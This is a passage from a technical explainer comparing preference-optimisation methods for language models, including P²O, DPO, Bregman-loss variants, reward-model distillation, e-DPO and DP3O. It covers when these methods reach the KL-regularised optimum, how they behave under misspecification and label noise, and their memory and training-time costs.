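*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies PPO's clipping to recorded preference pairs. The method, P²O, multiplies each response's β log(π_θ/π_ref) by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under a recent snapshot of the policy. The loss uses the smaller of the margins computed with and without clipping these ratios. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. At the start of each round, all the ratios are 1, so the margin is the same as DPO's.

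P²O has been interpreted as mirror descent with KL as the divergence, but its clip is weaker than PPO's. A clipped token in PPO has no gradient because the advantage is a fixed number, whereas the log-ratio in P²O is trainable, so the margin can keep growing after the clip takes effect. The clip also applies only to the recorded responses, so it does not limit the probabilities of any others.

The experiments used 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs from each of three datasets, with models of up to 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the policy ranked the test pairs correctly and did not assess the quality of the text it generated. Average accuracy over the nine combinations of model and dataset was 61.0% for DPO, 61.7% for P²O and 64.7% for a variant based on KTO. The paper claims that its own methods took the top two places in every case, but its table gives P²O 63% and DPO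 77% in one of them. On the smallest model, P²O stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did, with a KL divergence per token of 0.87 against 1.13. The paper did not compare its methods with PPO.

### When the two routes share an optimum

Both methods reach the KL-regularised optimum if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the comparisons connect all possible responses, the number of votes is unlimited, and the networks are flexible enough.

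Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of this equivalence that holds for any dataset, however small or incomplete. Training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning has the same solutions as DPO if optimisation is exact, the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy does through its log-probabilities, and the network can represent the best policy. Swamy and colleagues point out that the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so it can lose information but not add any, and that sampling from the policy can't add any either.

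Fresh responses aren't necessary for reaching the optimum either. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, minimise the variance of

r(y) − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

over the responses to a prompt. At the KL optimum this quantity is the same for every response (1.03 in the example), so its variance is zero wherever the responses came from. They prove that the optimum is the only policy with zero variance, provided that every response the reference model could write can appear in the data.

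The usual policy gradient with a KL penalty lacks this property. Tang, Cohen and colleagues show in a small simulation that it misses the optimum when the responses are sampled from the reference model instead of the current policy. In the three-response example with β = 1, it drives the probability of A to zero and settles near 0.52 for B and 0.48 for C. An algorithm that assumes samples from the current policy can therefore converge to the wrong solution on other data, even when the data cover every response and every reward is exact.

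### Fresh responses

As training changes the policy, the recorded pairs resemble its outputs less, while newly sampled responses show its current mistakes. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons from 2024 that all found online training beat purely offline training.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that, in one of those comparisons, Yunhao Tang and colleagues used IPO as a common framework and found that offline-trained policies classified pairs better, while online-trained policies wrote better responses. The gap persisted with other losses and with larger models.

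A new Bregman generator is therefore unlikely to close this gap, because it adds no new pairs. A BPO loss could replace the DPO loss in online training, but pairs in which one response is certain to win would then cause the same problem as pairs with a single vote, especially for SBA with a positive λ.

### Responses missing from the data

In the earlier example with votes on only A and C, the DPO loss does not determine the probability of B. A reward model trained on the same votes has no data on B either, but it still gives B a score, and the KL penalty then applies to B as well. If that score lies between those of A and C, the optimal probability of B is between 13% and 53% when β = 1.

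The advantage depends on that score being reasonable. If the reward model mistakenly gives B a score of 5, reinforcement learning will train the language model to produce B about 96% of the time. Fresh responses help only if a person or a better model checks them.

Changing the loss generator can't reduce the damage from a mistaken score, but changing the penalty can, for example by adding Huang and colleagues' χ² term.

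### Reward models that generalise differently

In practice, a reward model and a policy trained on the same comparisons don't represent the same functions, because the policy's implicit reward is computed from the token probabilities it also uses to generate text.

Swamy and colleagues propose that this matters when checking an answer is easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. A simple reward model can then be learned from few comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple reward models, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the DPO loss for both online and offline training so that a difference between optimisers could not explain the results. Their proposal had the most support of the explanations they examined. They found evidence against the view that online training performs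 better solely because it stays closer to the reference model or makes optimisation easier.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model. They trained a large reward model to act as the annotator, relabelled the Anthropic-HH data with it, and trained smaller Pythia models on the new labels. The separate reward model matched the annotator's probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses.

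In a further test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward could memorise every label, while the separate reward model did no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the output layers. The reward model's output layer has one weight per hidden feature, whereas the policy's has one for every combination of feature and vocabulary token. In their theorem, the bound on the error loosens as the class of functions grows, but the theorem covers only finite classes, and they treat it as a guide to how error scales.

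A different generator would not affect the policy's ability to memorise labels, but it could change which ones the policy memorises first. SBA with a positive λ would probably make memorisation worse, because it gives more weight to pairs the policy already fits.

### Misspecified models

Whether reinforcement learning with a reward model does better than direct preference optimisation also depends on which network, the reward model or the policy, is too limited to represent the truth. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows theoretically that the two methods behave differently under different kinds of misspecification, and supports this with experiments on small language models.

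The three-response example shows how either method can outperform the other. Suppose the policy can't change the ratio of A to B, which is 5 to 3 under the reference model. Given the exact rewards, reinforcement learning finds the best policy that meets this constraint, which writes C 56% of the time when β = 1. The policy DPO finds depends on which pairs are in the data. It writes C 65% of the time if annotators compare C only with A, 40% if they compare it only with B, and 51% if the two pairs are equally common.

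Suppose instead that the policy is flexible but the reward model must give A and B the same reward. With the same equal mix of pairs, the two-stage route gives probabilities of 0.31, 0.18 and 0.51, so A remains more likely than B. With votes on every pair, DPO recovers the correct probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

For the limited policy in this example, the choice of generator makes no difference. The policy gives both comparisons with C the same margin, so only the average vote matters, and every BPO loss has the same minimum. In other cases the generator does change the compromise, as it did for votes that contradict the Bradley–Terry model. But no generator gives the best compromise in every case, and developers rarely know which kind of misspecification they have.

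### Reward-model distillation

Distillation keeps the reward model but drops reinforcement learning. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, train the policy to match the reward model's differences:

( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − u )²,

where u is the margin of y₁ over y₂. This is the squared-error Bregman divergence between two reward differences. It is also what the variance loss of Tang, Cohen and colleagues becomes with two responses per prompt, up to a constant factor.

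The target is always finite, so a single vote no longer pushes the margin towards infinity. The pairs need no human labels, because the reward model can score any two responses. Fisch and colleagues prove that the method reaches the KL optimum for the given reward if the data cover every pair of responses. The proof doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, but like BPO's theorem, it assumes coverage that no real dataset has.

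e-DPO trains the policy against several reward models at once, to guard against any one of them being wrong. For each batch, the policy learns to match whichever reward model it already fits best, while a term based on KL(π_ref‖π) keeps it near the reference model. In theory, this favours a policy that improves on the reference model even under the least favourable reward model in the set.

Their main test simulated biased data. A reward model supplied the true preferences between summaries, and the longer summary won in 61% of the pairs with a clear difference in length. The researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When it won half the time or less, all the distilled methods significantly outperformed DPO and IPO, and e-DPO generally did best. When it won more than 60% of the time, plain distillation did best.

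e-DPO's success depended on knowing the bias in advance. Its five reward models were trained on subsets of the data that differed in how often the longer response was preferred, so some of them lacked the bias of the full training set. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run brought no improvement.

The differences were small on Anthropic's helpfulness data with no added bias. With another language model as judge, e-DPO beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, plain distillation beat it in 65.6%, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. Head to head, e-DPO beat DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%, and plain distillation tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

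Distillation could also make the BPO losses safer to use. If the reward model predicts that y₁ wins with probability p, training can minimise p ℓ(u) + (1 − p) ℓ(−u) for any BPO loss ℓ. At the minimum, u equals the reward model's log-odds for every generator, including SBA with λ = 1, whose loss has no lower bound on a single vote. The generator would still determine how much each error counts.

### Offline and iterated training on the same data

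Zhang and colleagues use the logistic version of this loss. Their method, DP3O, mixes the reward model's predicted probability with the recorded vote. On Pythia 2.8B, they compared it with DPO, three rounds of iterated DPO, and the plain distillation used by Fisch and colleagues. Every method began with the same comparisons. They also used the large reward model that supplied the labels to judge the results. The win rates average comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses.

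| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26% | 49.13% | 37.62% | 0.92 |
| Plain distillation | 64.59% | 55.26% | 37.83% | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 67.95% | 59.60% | 39.89% | 1.55 |
| Iterated DPO, round 1 | 41.24% | 40.85% | 19.34% | – |
| Iterated DPO, round 2 | 61.84% | 44.15% | 12.80% | – |
| Iterated DPO, round 3 | 72.69% | 54.40% | 11.33% | 2.67 |

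With clean labels, iterated DPO was clearly best, although it needed all three rounds to overtake ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterated DPO, but it scored 4.7 points lower. DP3O uses a reward model but no fresh responses, and it closes about half the gap between DPO and iterated DPO. This supports their view that much of the benefit of iteration comes from the reward model, though fresh responses may account for much of the rest.

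The ranking of the methods reverses when 45% of the labels are flipped. The reward model then learns little, but iterated DPO treats its predictions as certain, so each round makes the policy worse. DP3O uses the reward model's probabilities, so it gets only a weak signal when the reward model is uncertain.

The set-up favours reward models because the simulated annotator was itself a reward model that followed Bradley–Terry. On larger models and a public preference dataset, DP3O's lead over DPO was smaller. With Mistral-7B, DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the rates were 19.3% and 18.2%. Kim and colleagues reported 19.1% for BPO on Mistral-7B, but they used a different training recipe, so comparing this figure with DP3O's doesn't show which method is better.

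Direct evidence on Bregman losses against a full reward-model pipeline is thin, and comes mainly from *BSO*'s comparison with Safe RLHF.

### Memory and training time

PPO trains a policy and a critic, and it also needs a reference model and a reward model. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues list several newer algorithms, including GRPO and RLOO, that save memory by estimating advantages without a critic.

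The table gives rough memory estimates for models with 7 billion parameters each. It assumes 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which is typical with the Adam optimiser, and 2 bytes for a frozen one. It leaves out the memory for intermediate results and for generating text.

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory | Generates responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and BPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | No |
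| Distillation, with stored scores | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB | No |
| Online DPO, or reinforcement learning without a critic | Policy | Reference and reward models | 140 GB | Yes |
| PPO | Policy and critic | Reference and reward models | 252 GB | Yes |

Removing the critic saves far more memory than removing the reward model. Online DPO needs about a tenth more memory than DPO by this count, and its main disadvantage is the extra time needed to generate and score responses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, iterated DPO took 2.9 times as long as DPO.

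Distillation took 1.7 times as long as DPO because it also requires training a reward model. Fisch and colleagues note that the reward model can score the whole dataset once, in parallel and before policy training, which is much faster than generating new text. The reward model can also be larger than the policy, because it isn't used after training.
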